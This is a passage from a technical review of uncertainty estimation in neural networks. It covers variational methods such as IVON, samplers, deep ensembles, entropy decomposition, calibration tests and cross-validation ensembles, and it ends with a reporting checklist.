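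The prior could also cause the effect, because a Gaussian on each weight may favour unsuitable functions. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reports that any one of these three factors can produce the effect alone. Augmentation may therefore explain the original experiment without being the only possible cause.

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) offers a condition that could cover all three. It proves that a wrong prior or likelihood leads to the effect only if the resulting posterior underfits, that is, gives too much weight to networks that fit the data poorly. Cooling moves probability towards networks that fit better. On this account, tuning the temperature is a reasonable repair, and the need for it is a sign of underfitting. If T is tuned, it is best to use validation data and report the value, because a posterior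 at T = 0.1 has a tenth of the variance in the example above.

### What scales now

IVON, short for improved variational online Newton, made independent Gaussians practical for much larger networks. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, designed it as a replacement for Adam, the standard optimiser for language models. Each step works as follows:

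1. Draw weights w from the current Gaussians, with means m and standard deviations σ.
2. Calculate the ordinary minibatch gradient g at w.
3. Estimate the curvature of the loss for each weight as g · (w − m)/σ², and add it to a running average h.
4. Move m against a running average of the gradient plus weight decay δm, divided by h + δ.
5. Set σ = 1/√(N(h + δ)), where N is the number of training examples.

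Estimating the curvature takes only one extra multiplication per weight. In a valley with curvature h and its lowest point at w*, the gradient is h(w − w*). Multiplying this gradient by (w − m)/σ² and averaging over the draws gives exactly h. An estimate from a single draw can be negative, so IVON adds a correction to the running average that keeps it positive. With 50,000 examples and h + δ = 0.02, the weight's standard deviation is 1/√(50,000 × 0.02), or about 0.03.

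Shen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 773 million weights on about 50 billion tokens. IVON reached a perplexity of 12.6, compared with 13.0 for AdamW (Adam with weight decay), using nearly the same amount of compute. On ImageNet, a 50-layer network trained with IVON reached 77.5% accuracy when its predictions were averaged over 64 draws of the weights, and 77.3% with the mean weights alone. The same network trained with SGD reached 76.6%. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from the way IVON trains, and averaging over draws added only 0.2 percentage points.

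They also compared methods on a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10:

| Method | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| One SGD network | 91.86% | 0.288 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.09% | 0.289 |
| Laplace, last layer only | 91.52% | 0.284 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.85% | 0.242 |
| SWAG | 92.45% | 0.230 |
| IVON | 92.71% | 0.219 |
| Deep ensemble of five SGD networks | 93.57% | 0.198 |
| Five separate IVON runs | 94.37% | 0.179 |

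Five ordinary networks did better than every method that used a single run, and five IVON runs did better still. Covering several basins and spreading out within each one therefore seem complementary. An earlier version of five-run IVON also won a 2021 competition that scored methods by how closely their predictions matched those of a reference posterior that took a lot of compute to produce.

IVON works poorly with batch normalisation. For GPT-2, averaging predictions over draws of the weights beat using the mean weights only with more than eight draws, each of which requires a separate pass through the network. Researchers still use IVON. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026), for example, applies it to models that learn from examples in their input.

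To save computation, researchers usually put a distribution on only a small part of a large language model's weights, such as the low-rank adapters described earlier. *Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026), which argues for sampling over other Bayesian methods, recommends this approach and cites an experiment that sampled 218 million of Llama 3's 8 billion weights. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, sampling raised a score for detecting unfamiliar text from 0.80 to 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but also raised the loss on English text from 4.20 to 4.40. All such methods treat the remaining weights as certain, so they leave out any uncertainty that comes from pretraining.

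Samplers have become much faster too, mainly because they now start from trained networks. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, developed a sampler called pSMILE, in which the particle moves at constant speed and only its direction changes. The noise comes entirely from the minibatches. This works if the noise is equally strong in all directions, but real gradient noise is uneven. On one test distribution with a known answer, uneven noise raised the sampler's error from 0.003 to 0.245. Rescaling each weight by the measured noise in its gradient reduced the error to 0.038.

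Sampling large networks also required a safeguard against unstable steps. The sampler measures the energy change at each step, undoes steps where it is unusually large, and adjusts the length of later steps accordingly. The table shows accuracy and log loss for two image networks. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 11 million weights | Imagenette, 22 million weights |
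|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 89.95%, 0.303 | 76.88%, 0.986 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 91.40%, 0.258 | 76.38%, 0.782 |
| pSMILE | 91.35%, 0.260 | 77.32%, 0.771 |

pSMILE clearly improved on the deep ensembles, at least in log loss, but the older cyclical method was just as good on CIFAR-10. The advantage of pSMILE lies more in ease of use. On a small language model, Sommer and colleagues varied the initial step size over four orders of magnitude. pSMILE always improved on the ensemble it was compared with, while another sampler failed badly when the step size was wrong.

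Sommer and Rügamer report that sampling now takes about as long as training the networks it starts from, where it used to take 10 or 100 times as long. In a small regression test, one chain of 1,000 samples matched a deep ensemble of 35 networks and took less time. But that network had only three hidden layers of 16 units, and every prediction required 1,000 passes, one for each sample. Sommer and Rügamer acknowledge that predictions from recent samplers can take up to 1,000 times as long as those from one network, even with the work spread over ten processors, and they call for ways to condense the samples into a smaller set. Until such methods are reliable, prediction time is a stronger objection to sampling than training time.

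### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

Andrew Wilson and Pavel Izmailov argued in 2020 that deep ensembles are approximately Bayesian. Prediction depends on the average over the posterior, and networks from several basins may estimate that average better than many similar networks from one basin. The HMC results support this argument. The ensemble of 50 networks agreed with HMC on 91.5% of the test pictures, as often as SGLD, an accepted Bayesian method, and more often than independent Gaussians.

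He and colleagues take the opposite view for very wide networks trained with squared loss, where they can compare the two distributions exactly and find that they differ. Sommer and Rügamer also consider ensembles a valid approximation only in special cases, though they see them as a good starting point for sampling.

The difference matters most as the ensemble grows. Suppose a posterior has two basins, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Networks in the first give a patient an 80% chance of recovery, and networks in the second give 20%, so the Bayesian prediction is 74%. If training reaches each basin half the time, the ensemble's prediction will approach 50% as members are added, whereas a correct sampler's would approach 74%. Ensemble members also don't reflect the width of each basin, which is why the one-weight ensemble has no spread.

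Both sides can therefore be right, because they use "approximate" differently. A small ensemble can come closer to the posterior's predictions than a formally Bayesian method with a poor approximation, but it isn't guaranteed to, and adding members won't necessarily bring it closer. The ensemble also differed from HMC on many of the corrupted pictures and was right more often, which weakens the case for judging a method by its closeness to the posterior.

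## Checking what the reported uncertainty covers

Ensembles, dropout masks and draws from a posterior all give several predictions for the same input. Software often condenses these predictions into two numbers labelled aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but the labels can be misleading.

### Splitting the entropy

The entropy of a prediction measures how undecided it is:

H = −Σ p ln p, summed over the classes

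It is zero when one class has probability 1. With two classes it is highest at 50% each, where it equals ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The entropy of an ensemble's pooled prediction splits into two parts:

entropy of the pooled prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement

The three members in the section on averaging predictions gave one class probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The entropies of these predictions are 0.325, 0.673 and 0.611 nats, which average 0.536. The pooled prediction of 0.6 has an entropy of 0.673, so the disagreement is 0.137 nats. If all three members had given 0.6, the pooled prediction and its entropy would not change, but the disagreement would be zero.

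This disagreement is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of member. If one of the three members gives the true probability, and each is equally likely to be that member, learning which one it is would reduce the uncertainty about the outcome by 0.137 nats on average. Researchers usually call the disagreement epistemic uncertainty and the average member entropy aleatoric uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that this is a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the kind of model and the inputs it receives.

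When there are two classes and the members' probabilities are fairly close, the disagreement is roughly the variance of those probabilities divided by 2p(1 − p), where p is the pooled probability. In the example this gives 0.06/0.48 = 0.125. The same variance therefore produces more disagreement when p is near 0 or 1. A standard deviation of 0.02 between members gives a disagreement of 0.0008 when p is 0.5, but 0.0042 when p is 0.05.

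Disagreement, like the ensemble gain, is approximately proportional to 1 − 1/M for an ensemble of M networks, so multiplying it by M/(M − 1) makes values from ensembles of different sizes comparable.

### How much comes from seeds and how much from data

The members of a deep ensemble share their training data, so their disagreement shows only training variability. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much this leaves out. Their method is a form of bootstrap:

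1. Give every training example a random positive weight.
2. Train a network on the weighted loss.
3. Repeat with fresh weights, and calculate the disagreement between the resulting networks.

With reweighting, unlike bagging, every network sees all the examples. Training networks with several seeds on each reweighted dataset splits their disagreement into a resampling part and a seed part. Suppose two seeds give 0.9 and 0.5 on one dataset, and 0.7 and 0.3 on another. The averages are 0.7 and 0.5 for the two datasets, and 0.6 overall.

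| Quantity | Nats |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the overall average | 0.673 |
| Average entropy of the two seed-averages | 0.652 |
| Average entropy of the four networks | 0.560 |
| Resampling part (0.673 − 0.652) | 0.021 |
| Seed part (0.652 − 0.560) | 0.092 |

For most of their datasets, Jain and Bates trained 25 networks with different seeds on each of 25 reweighted versions of the data, plus an ordinary ensemble of 25 networks. They fitted a line through the origin to estimate how large the uncertainty from resampling was relative to the uncertainty from seeds across the test inputs.

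| Task | Training examples | Resampling part relative to seed part | Ordinary ensemble's disagreement relative to seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| News topics | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

An ordinary ensemble therefore measures the seed part of the uncertainty well, and that part was larger than the resampling part in all four tasks. On skin lesions, however, the resampling part, which an ordinary ensemble misses, was two-thirds as large as the seed part.

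Two features of the skin-lesion task could explain this. With only 900 pictures, reweighting the data changes the evidence more than it would in a larger dataset. The networks also used fixed features from a pretrained model, so only a small two-layer classifier started from random weights, which limits the effect of the seed. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it does show that an ensemble may not cover most of the uncertainty when a small classifier is trained on a small dataset.

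Jain and Bates also prove that their bootstrap estimate approaches the Bayesian mutual information as the dataset grows. The proof assumes that some setting of the weights gives the true probabilities, that different weights give different predictions, and that training finds the best fit. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the first two assumptions are doubtful for neural networks. If training always found a single best fit, the seed part would be zero, so the proof doesn't show that seed disagreement in a real network matches a posterior. The measured ratios don't depend on the proof.

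### The uncertainty of the ensemble itself

Disagreement describes how much single networks vary, but the user receives their average. Averaging m networks divides the training part of the variance by m and leaves the data part unchanged (see the section on averaging predictions). By Jain and Bates's ratios, the data part is larger once the ensemble has more than about nine members on CIFAR-10, and with only two on skin lesions. This calculation is rough because they measured entropy rather than variance. Jain and Bates suggest that a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than extra data would. That is reasonable advice for someone with a single network, but it soon stops applying as the ensemble grows.

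Estimating the data part of an ensemble's variance directly takes a lot of computation, because it requires training a whole ensemble on each resampled dataset. Huang and colleagues avoid this for very wide regression networks by using one extra network to remove the training part. The extra network starts from the same weights as the original but trains on targets of zero (more generally, on the average output of untrained networks). Subtracting its prediction from the original's cancels the effect of the starting weights.

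The two-weight model from the second section shows how the effect of the start cancels when two training runs share it. From the start (0.3, −0.1), training on the input (1, 1) with target 1 ends at (0.7, 0.3), which predicts 0.7 for the input (1, 0). Training from the same start with target 0 ends at (0.2, −0.2), which predicts 0.2, so the difference is 0.5. From the start (−0.2, 0.4), the two predictions are 0.2 and −0.3. Their difference is also 0.5, which is the average difference over all seeds. The cancellation is exact because the model is linear. It may fail in deep networks of ordinary width, because they can settle in different basins.

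### Errors that all members share

Even a perfect measure of how predictions vary with the seed and the training data would miss bias, the error that remains after averaging over all seeds and all datasets of the same size. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* that bias is part of epistemic uncertainty, because a better model could remove it, but that it cannot be detected from the spread of predictions.

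In regression, bias can also inflate the aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose the true mean is 10 and the noise has variance 1, but strong weight decay makes every member predict 8. The squared errors average 1 + 2² = 5, so each member learns to predict a variance of 5. The ensemble's aleatoric uncertainty is then 5 and its epistemic uncertainty is 0, but only 1 of that 5 is noise, and the other 4 is error that a better model could remove.

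Jiménez and colleagues trained an ensemble of ten networks on an artificial curve with a rapidly changing, almost noiseless stretch on the left. The ensemble fitted that stretch badly and overestimated the noise there, yet its members disagreed little. To measure the variance due to data and training together, they also trained networks with ten seeds on each of 20 freshly drawn datasets. The ensemble's disagreement was smaller than this variance, as were the uncertainty estimates from the other methods they tested, including bootstrapped ensembles.

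They recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that could be removed. This is sensible, but no method guarantees that its estimates are lower bounds. In the one-weight example in the section on dropout, the spread over masks stayed at 1 even when the exact uncertainty was 0.0005.

*Can we trust our models?* (2026), a reply, accepts part of the criticism. It proves that if a method's distribution over possible predictions is calibrated, its width cannot encode bias, but argues that people can still trust such a method locally. Someone still has to establish that the distribution is calibrated, and a narrow spread doesn't show this.

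Ravanbakhsh and colleagues express the problem in terms of loss. They call the ensemble gain the visible part of a member's avoidable loss, and the avoidable loss of the pooled prediction the invisible part:

average member loss − irreducible loss = ensemble gain + (pooled loss − irreducible loss)

In the earlier example, the members predict 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. If the true probability is 0.9, a perfect prediction has an expected loss of 0.325, the members average 0.665, and the pooled prediction of 0.6 has 0.551. Pooling therefore removes 0.114 of the loss, which is the visible part, and leaves 0.226 more than a perfect prediction would have, which is the invisible part. If the true probability is 0.6, the pooled prediction is perfect and the invisible part is zero. The members' disagreement is 0.137 in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which case applies.

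Measuring the invisible part requires an estimate of the irreducible loss, which is uncertain for real text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the visible share generally grew with model size, but slowly. The curves they fitted for one family of models imply that making the models ten times larger would raise a visible share of 20% to about 23%.

Disagreement can still help find difficult inputs. The same team used a much larger model as a stand-in for the truth and estimated the avoidable loss at each point in a text. Among the larger public models, disagreement predicted this loss better than the entropy of a single model. This test would also miss any mistakes that the large model shares with the smaller ones.

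### Why disagreement shrinks in larger models

The amount of disagreement depends on how much averaging takes place before anyone measures it, as well as on what the model knows. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, shows this with 24 existing CIFAR-10 networks. He grouped them in different ways, from 24 single networks to two groups of 12, then averaged within each group and compared the groups. Larger groups disagreed less, even on photographs of house numbers, which none of the networks had trained on. The total disagreement among the 24 networks stayed the same, but more of it was within the groups and less was between them.

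Kirsch found a similar decline when single networks were made wider. In ensembles of ten small networks trained on MNIST, the predictions of wider networks differed less on both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, while accuracy stayed about the same. He suggests that a wide network may average over many internal sub-networks. In support, he extracted ten different sub-networks from one wide network and recovered much of the missing disagreement, but he acknowledges that this doesn't prove the explanation.

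He also suggests a link with neural tangent kernel theory, and writes that under this theory infinitely wide networks all reach the same function whatever their starting weights. The theory in the second section doesn't support this for standard networks, because part of the random starting function remains in the trained network's predictions.

Less disagreement doesn't necessarily make unfamiliar inputs harder to recognise. In the MNIST experiment, the wider networks were slightly better at distinguishing digits from pictures of clothing, because this depends on the order of the scores rather than their size. But in the CIFAR-10 experiment, detection slowly got worse as the groups grew. A hospital that refers cases above a fixed level of disagreement should therefore choose that level again whenever it changes the model's size.

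### Tests that match the decision

Disagreement between networks doesn't show whether their predictions are correct, so the reported uncertainty has to be tested against outcomes. The usual first test is a calibration check, which sorts the predictions into bins by the probability given to the chosen class and compares the average probability in each bin with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If one bin has 600 predictions with an average probability of 90%, of which 85% are correct, and the other has 400 with an average probability of 60%, of which 60% are correct, the error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.03.

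Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a language model that ignores the context and always predicts each token's overall frequency. It is perfectly calibrated, and the members of an ensemble of such models would all agree. Its log loss would be worse than that of a model that used the context, because the second model would give the correct tokens higher probabilities. Calibration and log loss should therefore be reported together.

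Selective prediction tests whether a system's mistakes tend to have higher uncertainty than its correct predictions. Suppose a system misclassifies 100 of 1,000 scans, and the hospital sends the 200 most uncertain to a doctor. If those 200 include 70 of the mistakes, the error rate on the rest falls from 10% to 30/800 = 3.75%. Choosing 200 scans at random would leave it at about 10%. The share of cases the system keeps is its coverage, and plotting the error rate against coverage shows the effect of every cut-off.

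Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared 14 methods on data that many people had labelled. They used the repeated labels to estimate the true probabilities, and from those the regret, which is a model's expected loss minus that of the best possible prediction. Some methods ranked near the top on one test and near the bottom on another.

Part of the reason is that the tests have different ideal scores. Suppose half of all people would label a blurred picture "cat" and half "dog", and a network gives each label 50%. Its answer has a high chance of being wrong, so a system meant to make few errors should leave the picture to a person. But the regret is zero, because no model could do better from that picture.

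| Decision | Ideal score | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases to leave to a person | Expected loss, including noise | Error rate at the planned coverage |
| Where a better model would help | Regret | Regret at each coverage, using repeated labels |
| Which inputs come from another source | How much more common the input is in that source than in the training data | Detection of known unfamiliar inputs |
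| Which examples to label next | Expected fall in error after retraining | Test error after labelling and retraining |

Paplhám and colleagues prove that when a system must limit both errors and regret, the best score is a weighted sum of the true noise and the regret, with at least as much weight on the regret as on the noise. In practice nobody knows either quantity exactly, so it is worth testing total entropy and disagreement separately.

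The usual measure of how well uncertainty scores separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC for one kind of unfamiliar input doesn't guarantee a high AUROC for another, and it doesn't measure whether the model's answers to familiar inputs are right.

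### What the comparisons found

Uncertainty estimates matter most, and are most likely to fail, when the data change after training. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of Bayesian and non-Bayesian classification methods under such shifts. Kirsch cites it as evidence that ensembles outperform more complex Bayesian approximations on many tasks.

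*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) followed the same protocol with an 18-layer network. It tested four options on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, heavily corrupted versions of them and photographs of house numbers. Deep ensembles had the best accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar pictures. Monte Carlo dropout improved on a single network, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% on ordinary pictures to 57.8% on corrupted ones, and its expected calibration error rose from 0.021 to 0.251. If that error was all overconfidence, its average confidence on the corrupted pictures was still about 83%.

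Deep ensembles don't always give the best uncertainty estimates. BatchEnsemble, which saves memory by sharing most weights among its members, did worse than a deep ensemble in the image tests. But *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) found it best on every uncertainty measure for one shifted tabular dataset. The deep ensemble had the most disagreement on that dataset, so more disagreement was not a reliable sign of better uncertainty estimates. On two other datasets, BatchEnsemble or dropout had the most disagreement.

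In August 2026, Saran and colleagues compared ensembles of ten networks, Monte Carlo dropout and variational Bayesian networks on genetic data. They changed one feature of the data at a time and aimed for similar accuracy with all three methods, so that differences in uncertainty would not simply reflect differences in accuracy.

Cutting the training examples of one cell type from 2,673 to 587 should have raised uncertainty about that type. The typical standard deviation of the predictions grew about 50-fold for the Bayesian networks and slightly more than doubled for the ensembles, but did not change for dropout. Dropout's predictions were already uncertain for every cell (see the section on dropout).

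They also swapped half the labels between two classes of protein-binding sequences. This adds noise to the outcomes, which in a well-specified Bayesian model would appear mainly in the average prediction. But with all three methods, the spread of predictions also rose most for the two affected classes. A large spread can therefore indicate bad labels as well as too little data.

The methods performed more similarly at recognising unfamiliar sequences. Saran and colleagues trained the models on human RNA and tested them on eight coronavirus genomes. The AUROC was 0.89 for dropout, 0.87 for the Bayesian networks and 0.84 for the ensembles. But with a cut-off that flagged 5% of human sequences, dropout flagged only 41% of the viral sequences, the Bayesian networks 35% and the ensembles 26%. Nobody had measured protein binding in those genomes, so the test could not show whether the unflagged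 predictions were right.

The Bayesian networks responded most consistently to changes in the data, but they were harder to train. On one task, one of five runs reached 65% accuracy while the others reached 92% to 95%. A comparison of uncertainty methods therefore needs several seeds too. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026), a study of sleep recordings, uses several seeds. It averages the results over five outside groups within each training seed, and tests total, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately.

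### Ensembles made from cross-validation folds

A different problem with some published ensembles is that their members did not train on the same data. Five-fold cross-validation divides the data into five parts and trains five networks, each leaving out a different part for testing. Averaging the five networks afterwards takes no extra training, but any two share only 75% of their training examples.

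nnU-Net, the standard software for outlining organs and tumours in medical images, trains its networks this way by default. Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Folds*, examined 14 studies that used ensembles to measure uncertainty in such images. Ten had used cross-validation folds, and seven of those ten called the result a deep ensemble.

The disagreement between folds mixes seed and data effects, and it doesn't measure data variability correctly. If the one-weight model, which predicts the average of its measurements, is trained on 100 measurements with standard deviation 1, the true standard deviation of its prediction over new datasets is 1/√100 = 0.1. But the training sets in five-fold cross-validation overlap so much that the five predictions would have a standard deviation of only about 0.1 × √(5/16) = 0.056. In a neural network, the seed effect adds to this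 spread, and the total has no simple interpretation.

Kirscher and colleagues used three sets of medical images to compare ensembles of five models trained on different folds with ensembles of five models trained on all the data with different seeds. Accuracy was almost the same. The seed ensembles had lower calibration errors, at 0.167 versus 0.193 on pelvic MRI scans, 0.183 versus 0.196 on CT scans, and 0.179 versus 0.199 on photographs of the retina. They also seemed slightly better at finding badly outlined cases, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

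On two of the three datasets, the uncertainty maps from the folds matched disagreement between human experts slightly better than those from the seed ensembles (correlations of 0.503 compared with 0.492, and 0.737 compared with 0.729). The team recommends seed ensembles for deciding which cases need review. It also recommends folds as a possible stand-in for ambiguity in the images, though this is based on very small differences.

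Each member of the seed ensembles also trained on all the data, while each fold member trained on only 80%, so the seed ensembles' better calibration could come partly from the extra examples. Training five seeds on the same 80% would separate the effect of the extra data from the effect of how the ensemble was built.

### A checklist

1. State what differs between the predictions: seeds, training data, dropout masks or draws of the weights. Give the number of members, and call an ensemble of folds a cross-validation ensemble.
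2. Say whether the score is total entropy, average member entropy or disagreement. Correct for the number of members before comparing ensembles of different sizes.
3. Check the calibration and log loss of the pooled prediction on data that played no part in training or tuning. Repeat this for any group of cases that matters separately.
4. Look for errors among the predictions with the least disagreement. If 300 such cases contain no error, the error rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence.
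5. With a small dataset, or a small classifier on fixed features, retrain on resampled data with several seeds for each sample.
6. Test the decision that the score will support, at the coverage or cut-off that people will actually use.
7. Repeat the tests on data from another time, place or instrument, and on the kinds of unfamiliar input that are likely to occur.
8. Build the whole ensemble more than once if possible, and report how much the test results vary.
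9. Choose the cut-off again after retraining, or after changing the size of the model or the number of members.
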